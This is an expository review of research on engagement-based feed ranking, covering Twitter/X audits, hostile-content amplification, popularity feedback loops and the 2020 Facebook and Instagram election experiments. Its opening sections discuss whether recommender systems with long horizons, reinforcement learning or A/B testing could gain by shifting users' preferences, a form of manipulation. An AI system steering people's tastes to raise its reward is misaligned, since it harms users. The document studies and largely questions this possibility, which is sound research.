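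The paper assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy and errs only in treating behaviour as a sign of preference. This gives a simpler explanation than Russell's for why people regret the time they spend on feeds. It also means that rising engagement is not evidence of a preference shift. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe the same gap in other fields between what an algorithm predicts and what its designers hope it will predict. In medicine, for example, a system may learn to predict a radiologist's quick diagnosis instead of a considered one.

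### Whether deployed rankers plan ahead

X's published ranker is largely myopic because it scores each post on the user's immediate reactions. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google, YouTube and the University of Texas, stated that most practical recommenders also estimated immediate engagement without considering longer-term effects on users' behaviour.

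But a formula made of immediate actions can still reward long-term effects. Under X's August weights, a 1% chance of a follow adds as much to a post's score as an 8% chance of a like. A follow is valuable to the platform mostly because of the posts the user will see later. By giving follows a high weight, staff make the ranker account for part of that later value, even though it does no planning.

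YouTube has gone further. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning system that YouTube used in production to pick candidates from millions of videos. The system credits each recommendation with the clicks or viewing time that follow, including discounted rewards from later recommendations. Russell worries about this kind of objective. But the system was one of several recommenders on the site, and its training data limited how well it could plan.

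The system could not experiment freely on users, so it learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which were skewed toward those recommenders' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender had mostly shown the worst ones. A learner that used the records without correcting for this settled on items in the middle. When each recorded recommendation was weighted by the probability that the new policy would make it, divided by the probability that the old one did, the learner found the best item.

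A full correction would also reweight every later recommendation in the sequence. Chen and colleagues left out most of this reweighting because it makes the estimates extremely noisy. Suppose that in the toy case the old ranker always followed a niche post with a broad one. The niche post would then lead to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 clicks in the records, less than the 1.0 for two broad posts, so the new system would keep showing broad posts. It would learn that two niche posts bring 1.1 clicks only if earlier recommenders had often shown niche posts in a row. A system trained this way can copy a successful sequence from earlier recommenders, but it has trouble discovering a new one.

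Newer methods reduce this limitation. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the correction across several steps, so the few records in which one niche post followed another would count for more. The method still trains only on records and, as the paper's title indicates, optimizes over a session, so it would miss a change in the user that benefits the ranker weeks later.

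Retention objectives reward a platform's software when users come back, which extends its horizon beyond one session. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) cites several works on the subject, including Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) thanks colleagues for putting "revisitation labels" into production, which suggests that a live system already learns from whether people return. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to Facebook's release of its own reinforcement-learning software as a sign that large platforms were adopting these methods. These sources don't establish how much of any feed long-horizon systems control.

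A/B testing can act as a slow substitute for planning. If staff give half the users more niche posts and compare average clicks after the first post, the niche group is behind, with 0.3 against 0.5. If they wait for the second post, it is ahead, with 1.1 against 1.0. The length of the test therefore sets the horizon, even when the ranker is entirely myopic. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism with their outer loop.

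The comparison is loose. Their loop copied whole neural networks, whereas a company tuning its scoring formula adjusts a few dozen weights, so it has far fewer ways to find a strategy for changing people. Companies can also assign users to new groups for each test. A user whose tastes shifted during one test may land in either group of the next, so the setting that caused the shift gains no further advantage. Long tests are also expensive, and some outcomes take months to appear. A/B testing probably rewards preference shifts that happen within a few weeks and mostly misses slower ones.

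### The sceptics' reply and the field evidence

Sceptics doubt that today's systems gain much by changing people. Matching posts to existing tastes is easier, and its benefits may outweigh any small gain from making someone more predictable. The toy case hides this difficulty by letting a single post raise the probability of a click from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose instead that each niche post raised it by a tenth of a percentage point. The ranker would have to show about 200 niche posts, losing 20 clicks, before they did as well as broad ones, and about 200 more to recover those clicks. Russell could reply that a heavy user scrolls past that many posts in a few days. But a system that optimizes for a single session would still usually not benefit, because the session would end too soon.

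Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can click less as recommendations pull their opinions away from where they started. In the model, a ranker that pushes these users too far loses engagement. This paper also relies on theory and numerical simulations, so it shows only that Russell's conclusion depends on how passive users are.

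Another objection to Russell's explanation is that opinions could shift on a platform even if no ranker had any incentive to shift them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many of social media's problems come from the algorithm and human behaviour together. American politicians, for example, became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. This makes Russell's explanation less necessary, but it doesn't make the shift in opinions less worrying.

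A recent field experiment shows how hard it is to identify a preference shift from behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. The campaign instead increased late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

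Luo and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the recommender, more than to any change in people's habits or tastes. The campaign exposed users to content the system would not normally have shown them, their responses revealed existing demand for it, and the system updated what it showed.

The toy case works the same way if no one's preferences change. Suppose that three users in eight already click on niche posts with probability 0.8 and the other five never do. The average click probability for niche posts is still 0.3. A ranker can show everyone one niche post, continue with niche posts for those who click, and give broad posts to the rest. It expects 0.3 clicks on the first post and 0.59 on each one after that, so by the fourth post its expected total is higher than if it had shown only broad posts. A longer horizon again favours the niche post, but here the gain comes from identifying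 users who already like niche posts.

Researchers can't easily distinguish these two cases using clicks on a ranked feed. Seeing that a change in clicks persists doesn't easily distinguish them either, because the ranker's updated predictions and any new accounts the user has followed will keep the feed different whether or not tastes have changed. Researchers would have to show people the same unranked selection of posts before and after they used the ranked feed. The average click rate on niche posts would still be 0.3 if the ranker had only found existing fans, but 0.8 if it had changed everyone as in the first version of the toy case.

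## What engagement ranking does to the mix of posts people see

Researchers can measure what a ranker shows its users more easily than whether it changes them. In an audit, they collect the posts that a ranked feed and a chronological feed would each show the same person at about the same time. The difference between the two lists is the effect of ranking, beyond the user's own choice of accounts.

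### Twitter's feed in February 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the audit with the most detail on users' reactions. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged each author's emotions and whether the tweet was political, and reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

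The raw shares below come from the supplement to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), an earlier draft. A "hostile" tweet is a left-leaning tweet that attacks someone on the right, or the reverse.

| Readers' judgment | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile tweets, as a share of all tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Hostile tweets, as a share of political tweets | 37% | 44% |
| Political tweets with an angry author | 52% | 62% |
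| Political tweets the user did not want | 16% | 22% |
| All tweets the user did not want | 13% | 13% |

The ranker barely changed how many political tweets people saw, but it replaced milder ones with angrier and more partisan ones. GPT-4's separate labels for the same tweets showed a similar pattern, so the participants' own politics probably don't explain the difference.

The published paper gives these differences in standard deviations, such as 0.24 SD for hostility and 0.47 SD for authors' anger. These aren't comparable to the effects on attitudes in the Facebook trials, because the SD here is the spread between users in the average content of their chronological feeds. A difference of 0.24 SD in hostility is 3.1 percentage points, or about one more hostile tweet in every 32.

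Users also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the opposing side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). On a scale from −2 to +2, the average effect of a tweet on feelings toward the opposing side went from −0.11 to −0.15. Users gave these answers immediately after reading each tweet, and Milli and colleagues caution that the feelings may not last.

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. But participants in the audit said they liked the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more overall (0.06 SD), and its political tweets less (0.18 SD). They still wanted most of the political tweets in both feeds, 56% in the ranked feed and 60% in the chronological one.

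The researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility made the feed much less hostile without adding more tweets from the user's own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform has thousands.

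Ranking also changed whose tweets appeared. The news agency Reuters had 532 tweets in the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones, probably because news outlets post so often. Elon Musk's count rose from 151 to 1,387, about one in twelve of all the ranked tweets collected. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, some of the effect the audit measured came from a staff decision rather than from predicting engagement.

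### Which parties gain reach

A control group that Twitter kept provides evidence that its ranking favoured the right before Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it withheld the new feed from a random 1% of accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter, and outsiders could not have run the study.

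"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared how many people saw a set of tweets in a group with ranked feeds and a group with chronological feeds. If 1% of the chronological group and 2% of the ranked group saw at least one tweet from a party, the party's amplification was 100%. The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference.

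Yet individual right-wing politicians did not get significantly more amplification than left-wing ones. Both findings can be true because a party's reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and on the chronological feed each politician reaches 10 people with no overlap, so each party reaches 20. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience to 20. If the first party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, the party still reaches 20, and its amplification is zero. If the second party's politicians reach 40 different people between them, its amplification is 100%.

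The study found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country, which does not support the idea that ranking favours extremes. Among American news sources, however, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones, although the size of these differences depended on whose ratings of media bias the researchers used.

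Huszár and colleagues point out that their control group saw retweets by people with ranked feeds, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranker, so the treatment changed over the years partly because of the experiment. And the measure counts someone who saw one tweet from a party the same as someone who saw fifty.

### Why hostile posts rise

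A ranker can learn to rank hostile posts higher without anyone programming it to. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and a ranker trained to predict shares will learn this. But people might share such posts without using the platform more.

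To test that, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a random group of them without telling them, and kept doing so for six weeks. It hid any text that its software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies on these users' screens and cut the average toxicity score of what they saw by 73%.

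A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. Facebook use dropped by 1.3 minutes a day, about 9%, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. The posts and comments they wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not edit what they wrote. Hostile content that ranking encourages people to write also appears in chronological feeds, so audits that use those feeds as a baseline probably understate ranking's effects.

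A platform that selects changes by engagement would tend to reject a filter for toxic posts that cut time on Facebook by 9%, even if its staff disliked those posts.

It is less clear whether the filter leaves users worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. They also seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, but not profane ones, though the researchers called this evidence only suggestive. The abstract of the May 2026 revision keeps the finding on curiosity but no longer mentions users' welfare.

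Other trials suggest that platforms can reduce hostility with little loss of engagement or enjoyment. Milli and colleagues cite one on Twitter in which ranking hostile political posts lower did not reduce likes and shares. In a two-month comparison, a feed that demoted toxic posts and very prolific posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, *researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). Enjoyment and advertising views are different measures, so this result does not contradict the browser experiment.

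### How feedback builds

These studies compare feeds, but none shows how a ranked feed gets its mix of posts. Users' actions change the ranking, which changes what later users do. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) analyses this feedback loop in theory. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet, Germano, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tests a small version of it with human participants.

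Their model has a list of ten news articles about one event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. Readers arrive one at a time, click on one article, and may then like or share it. The software sorts the articles by points:

points for the clicked article = 1, or 1 + η if the reader also likes or shares it

The number η (eta) sets the reward for active engagement, and λ (lambda) sets the degree of personalization. Left, centre and right readers each have their own list. An action by someone in one group counts in full on that group's list but is multiplied by 1 − λ on the other two. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on that group's actions.

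In the first experiment, 432 Americans used lists of articles in random order, so the researchers could measure behaviour without feedback. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article would be roughly 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as an otherwise identical one in tenth place. Readers favoured articles that matched their own position. After clicking, about half of the readers at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

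These habits are enough to start the loop. Suppose ten moderate and ten extreme right-wing readers each click on an article matching their views, with η = 100 and λ = 1. If an average of 3.5 moderate and 4.7 extreme readers like or share their article, the moderate article earns 10 + 350 = 360 points and the extreme one 10 + 470 = 480. The extreme article then ranks higher, so the next moderate reader is more likely to click on it. On a shared list, clicks from the left and centre would offset some of its advantage.

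In simulations using the measured behaviour, raising either η or λ produced more extreme clicks and a wider gap between left and right. Personalization had the stronger effect on the gap. Both measures levelled off after 200 to 300 interactions.

The second experiment tested this with 1,534 people and lists that updated as they clicked. The researchers ran 24 lists, three for each combination of four topics and two settings, with about 253 interactions per list. One setting was neutral (η = 0, λ = 0) and the other combined full personalization with a large reward (η = 100, λ = 1). With the combined setting, the average position of extreme-right articles on the right-wing readers' list was 3.2, compared with 7.7 on the neutral list. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news.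 Centrist participants showed no significant change.

The results match the simulations closely, which supports the explanation, but the setup favoured the loop more than most feeds would. At η = 100, a like counts as much as a hundred extra clicks. Participants had to choose an article about vaccination, immigration, climate change or gender policies, and could not skip to other kinds of posts. The experiment changed both settings together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The researchers measured clicks but did not measure beliefs.

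### The idea of dose

Dose is the amount of a given kind of content that a person sees. Every item in the popularity experiment was political, so changing the order greatly changed the political content people saw. Real feeds mix politics with other content. Politics made up 6.9% of the median American user's Facebook feed in 2020, so even a large change to the ranking can have little effect on political exposure.

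Suppose a Facebook user sees 200 posts a day, about 14 of them political. If ranking raises the hostile share of political posts from 37% to 44%, as it did on Twitter, the user sees about six hostile posts a day instead of five. Exposure to hostile posts was higher on Twitter, where roughly a quarter of the tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit were political. Even there, someone who reads 30 tweets in a session would see about one more hostile tweet than on the chronological feed. The toxicity experiment also combined a small absolute change with a large relative one, since hiding 7% of the text removed nearly three-quarters of the toxicity.

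People's exposure to hostile tweets also depends on how much they read. If ranking raises the share of hostile tweets from 8.5% to 11.6% and also makes someone read 20% more tweets, the number of hostile tweets they read rises by 64%, not 36%. An experiment that measures only the composition of the feed would miss the effect of the extra reading.

Exposure also varies widely between users. About 30% of the feeds in the Twitter audit had no political tweets in the first ten, so other users saw many more than average. Small differences also add up, since one more hostile post a day comes to several hundred a year. And a single memorable post might affect someone more than fifty forgettable ones, which counting posts can't capture. Still, before expecting a change of feed to alter political attitudes within weeks, it helps to know how many political posts it added or removed.

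### Where the audits disagree

The audits agree most about emotion. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) lists several audits of Twitter and X in which ranking favoured emotional, toxic or divisive posts. The audits agree less about whether ranking keeps people among like-minded voices. Bouchaud and colleagues, in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), found that for far-left users, ranking amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (interval 5% to 43%). Milli and colleagues found that ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%. These results probably differ partly because Bouchaud and colleagues measured accounts that users already followed, while the ranked feeds in Milli and colleagues' audit also included accounts they didn't follow.

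Findings on the far right also differ. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter amplified Germany's far-right AfD less than moderate parties in 2020. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X's default feed showed more content from the AfD than from any other party, and that politicians of the governing Social Democrats appeared far less often than their number of posts would predict. The 2025 study compared appearances in the feed with the number of posts, not with a chronological feed, so a party whose posts attract more likes and reposts would score higher on its measure. The results could also differ because X changed between 2020 and 2025.

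TikTok gives users less control over what appears. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with accounts the researchers controlled. Accounts that started with Republican content received a systematically different mix of partisan videos from accounts that started with Democratic content. These experiments show how the ranker responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour, but real people may behave differently, for example by skipping half the videos.

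X has since replaced the rankers measured in the 2020 and February 2023 audits, and the mix of sources has changed too. Accounts the user followed supplied 57% of the ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' data, but only 20% in the German study two years later. The ranking may well still favour hostile posts, since users still respond to them, but the 2023 percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

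According to the German study, X now uses an algorithm to order the "Following" tab too, though it gives priority to recent posts. The tab therefore no longer provides a chronological baseline, so anyone repeating the 2023 audit would have to assemble one from data that X has largely closed to outside researchers.

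## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election experiments

Audits record what a feed shows people, but measuring its effect on their opinions requires changing the feed for some users and surveying them afterwards. The largest trials of this kind come from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of university researchers and Meta staff. Around the presidential election, the team ran three trials that changed which posts appeared in the feed, one that paid people to leave the platforms, and one that removed political advertisements. Other papers from the project use Facebook's records of its American users to describe who saw political news and how misinformation spread.

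### Who controlled what

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the public affairs school where one of the lead authors works, the academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta agreed to reject them only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The team also registered its analysis plans before it had the data, so neither side could choose the most convenient analysis after seeing the results.

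Meta still controlled much of the project, since it paid for the research, placed the invitations, altered the feeds and held the raw records. According to the notes to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, Meta staff wrote the code that processed the raw platform data, and the outside researchers reviewed and approved it. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, did the fieldwork with participants. Neither the academics nor their universities received money from Meta for taking part, although several academics declared other ties to the company, including research grants, fees and paid travel.

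Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Iyer reports that he called the studies rigorous and transparent but wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers." The safeguards protect readers better against suppressed results than against a narrow choice of questions. Other academics can check the published analyses by applying for de-identified data held in an archive at the University of Michigan.

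### Who took part

Meta placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. Iyer reports that Meta showed them to 14.6 million adult Americans for the Facebook feed trials, and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. These volunteers were not typical users. Those in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. In the trial that reduced posts from like-minded sources, half of the participants had a college degree and 54% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

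The researchers corrected for this by weighting the survey answers, so that people from groups with too few volunteers counted for more. Weighting can fix imbalances in traits the researchers measured, such as ideology and activity on Facebook, but not in other traits that lead one person in seventy-five to accept such an invitation.

The three feed trials ran from 24 September to 23 December. Participants answered two surveys before the feed change and three during it. In the like-minded trial, the attitude results come from the surveys of 4–18 November and 9–23 December, roughly six to eight and eleven to thirteen weeks after the change began. These trials are usually described as three months long, which slightly overstates how much exposure people had had when they gave their opinions.

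### A chronological feed instead of a ranked one

Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed, the most direct alternative to ranking. They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave some of them the chronological feed, while the rest kept the default. They predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, knowledge of the campaign, and political participation.

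Time and activity on both platforms dropped sharply, and some of that time went to competitors. Over the study, the switched users spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (up 36%) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (up 20%), or about five more minutes a day combined.

The chronological feed changed the mix of posts, but not clearly for better or worse. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, which agrees with the Twitter audits' finding that engagement ranking favours hostile posts. But political content and content from untrustworthy sources rose on both platforms. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from a base of about 3%. Facebook's algorithm had evidently been ranking such sources lower, which a feed sorted only by time cannot do.

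Ranking accounted for little of the like-minded content. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics made up 53.7% of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Most of this content remained without ranking, presumably because it came from the friends, Pages and groups that people had chosen. The share from sources with opposing politics also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, as people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

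None of this produced a detectable change in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge or turnout. Guess and colleagues report that the trial had enough statistical power to detect an effect on affective polarization of 0.032 SD or larger on either platform. Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In the invented thermometer example, 0.032 SD is 0.8 degrees, so the trial would probably have detected an effect if the chronological feed had narrowed the average gap between the parties from 50 degrees to 49.

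### A feed without reshares

Reshares were an obvious feature to test because Facebook's 2018 formula had rewarded them heavily and the company's staff had found misinformation unusually common among them. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a trial of about 23,000 Facebook users in which a randomly chosen group saw no reshared posts from friends, Pages or groups for three months.

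Removing reshares cut friends' posts by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, and posts from groups (up 8 points) and Pages (up 2 points) replaced them. People saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked on fewer partisan news stories, and reacted to fewer posts. They spent only about 5% less time on Facebook. The control group spent 73% more time there than the average monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more.

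Removing reshares also left people less informed, lowering their scores on questions about recent news by about 0.07 SD. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares takes away more good information than bad. The drop is clear within the sample, but the researchers were less certain it would hold for all Facebook users.

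The researchers had expected polarization to fall but found no significant change. They also detected no effect on trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence. The trial is discouraging for feed designers because its one effect on what people knew was harmful.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues first measured how much of people's Facebook feeds came from like-minded sources. Their data covered American adults who used Facebook in the summer of 2020, when about 231 million people logged in each month. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources, but few users got nearly all of it from them. About 21% got more than three-quarters of their feed from such sources, and 23% got less than a quarter. The figures were similar for daily users.

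A post counted as "like-minded" if its source shared the user's political leaning, whatever the post was about. A Facebook model gave every user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A Page's score was the average for the people who followed it or shared its posts, and a group's score was calculated similarly from its members. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A conservative user's holiday photos were therefore like-minded content for a conservative friend. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included such posts because people's social and political identities overlap, and a post can signal political affiliation without mentioning politics.

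The researchers moved every like-minded post lower in the treated group's feeds. They used the strongest demotion that did not leave some users' feeds nearly empty in a pre-test. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, so the trial can't show what a feed with more of it would do. They also set a rule for stopping before the election if the treatment harmed participants' welfare much more than expected.

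The changes are easier to picture as posts per day than as percentages.

| What the average participant saw | Control group | Treated group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts viewed per day | 267 | 255 |
| Like-minded posts per day | 143 | 92 |
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Share from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Share from sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
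| Share of uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Share from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The treated group lost about 51 like-minded posts a day and gained only about 16 from the other side, because most people follow few sources that disagree with them. Uncivil posts fell only slightly, from a little over eight a day to a little over seven. Treated users liked and clicked on more posts from the other side in total, but at a lower rate per post, so they may have been scrolling past much of the new material.

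Seven of the eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, had estimated effects of 0.03 SD or less. On the eighth, which combined vote choice and opinions of the candidates, people with fewer like-minded posts became slightly more consistent with their own side, by 0.056 SD, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.111. This effect was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests, and it was in the opposite direction from what critics of echo chambers would predict. It is also largely why the paper claims to rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures.

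Nyhan and colleagues estimated that the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect was 0.019 SD for affective polarization alone. The interval on the weighted estimate was wider, about 0.03 SD on either side. They also tested whether the treatment worked in particular groups, such as strong partisans, people with low digital literacy, or those who began with the most like-minded feeds. None of the 272 planned subgroup estimates was significant after adjustment.

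The control groups in all three Facebook feed trials saw 53.7% like-minded content and 20.7% content from the other side. These identical figures suggest that the trials shared one control group. If so, a control group that was unusual by chance would have skewed all three results in the same direction, so the trials confirm one another less strongly than three separate experiments would.

### Paying people to leave

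Unlike the feed trials, which kept people on the platforms, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) tested what happened when people left. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 673,388 clicked on the invitation. Of those, 52,821 agreed to take part and said they would deactivate their accounts for the payments on offer. The final sample was the 19,857 who completed the first survey, could be matched to Meta's records and had been using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, or about one in 530 of the people invited. A parallel trial on Instagram had a final sample of 15,585.

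A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 for staying off for one week. Because everyone had a break in the first week, the two groups' experiences differed only from 30 September to 3 November. The researchers gave both groups a break so that they would feel they were in the same kind of study and be similarly likely to finish it.

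Most people kept their side of the bargain. About 90% of participants had used their platform on a given day before the trial, and only 15–20% of the deactivation group did so during the five weeks. The paper adjusts for the remainder. It gives each person a compliance score:

compliance = (control group's share of days on the platform − this person's share) ÷ control group's share

Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who used the platform as often as the average control participant scores 0. The deactivation group averaged about 0.83. The reported effects are for people whom the payment persuaded to stay away, so they are somewhat larger than the assignment effects. For instance, an assignment effect of 0.026 SD becomes about 0.031 SD.

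Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent roughly 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced about a quarter of the lost time. They didn't make up for the missing news elsewhere, and reported getting political information from all sources, including television, about one time fewer per week, from an average of 26.

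A deactivation experiment removes the ranker together with friends' posts, groups, advertisements and the habit of checking the app. It compares using Facebook with whatever people do instead, so any of these changes could cause the result.

Leaving the platforms clearly changed some outcomes. An index of political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. News knowledge also fell by 0.098 SD among people who left Facebook. For example, they were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. In the control group, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher on news knowledge than other participants.

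At the same time, people who left Facebook seemed better at spotting false claims. They were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, and their score for telling true claims from false ones rose by 0.042 SD, though the increase was not significant after adjustment. Facebook appears to spread both news and falsehoods, so its effects on what people know can partly cancel out in an overall knowledge score.

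According to Iyer's account of a later paper from the same trials, leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 SD. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not significant after adjustment. The trials could evidently detect effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

Turnout did not change detectably in either self-reports or state voting records, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. For issue polarization and belief in the election's legitimacy, they rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. However, among the people who had used Facebook most, access to it lowered belief in the election's legitimacy.

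### Two estimates that missed the threshold

Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would ordinarily count as statistically significant, since its 95% interval runs from −0.062 to just below zero, but it was insignificant under the team's preregistered rule.

Eight main outcomes on two platforms make 16 tests. If leaving had no effect on anything, a 5% threshold would still produce 0.8 false positives on average. The team therefore required each result to have a Q-value, which is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests, below 0.05. The Q-value for affective polarization was 0.189 on Facebook and 0.190 on Instagram.

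The rule applies to each platform's estimate separately, but the two estimates have the same sign and are nearly the same size. If the two samples don't overlap and the true effect is the same on both platforms, a simple pooled estimate is −0.031 SD, with an interval from about −0.05 to −0.01. This calculation was not part of the registered plan, and picking one outcome out of eight to pool risks the error that the rule guards against. Still, it suggests that a tiny effect is more likely than none. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978.

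The estimated effect on votes has attracted more interest. The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1, and anything else, including not voting, as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a confidence interval from −0.046 to −0.005. The Q-value was 0.076, so the result narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

Each switch from Trump to Biden lowers a person's score by 2, so the average score would fall by 0.026 if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched, or if 26 in every 1,000 stayed home instead of voting for Trump. (The paper describes these as shares of Trump voters, but the score is an average over all participants.) The paper puts the corresponding change in Trump's share of the two-party vote at 1.16 percentage points, which could decide a close election. The trial itself involved too few people to affect the result.

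Three findings give reason to take the estimate seriously. About a fifth of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would, which means many people were still open to change. The effect does not reach zero even under the worst assumptions about who dropped out. Several related estimates point the same way, though none is significant on its own. For instance, among people who left Facebook, turnout fell slightly for Republicans and rose slightly for Democrats.

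The main reason for doubt is that Trump's favourability fell by only 0.013 SD. In the control group, a one-SD difference in favourability goes with a difference of 0.6 in the vote score, so one would expect the vote score to fall by about 0.008, less than a third of the estimated fall. Even the largest drop in favourability within the interval would imply a fall of only 0.018. Either leaving Facebook changed votes mostly through something other than people's opinion of Trump, or part of the estimate is due to chance.

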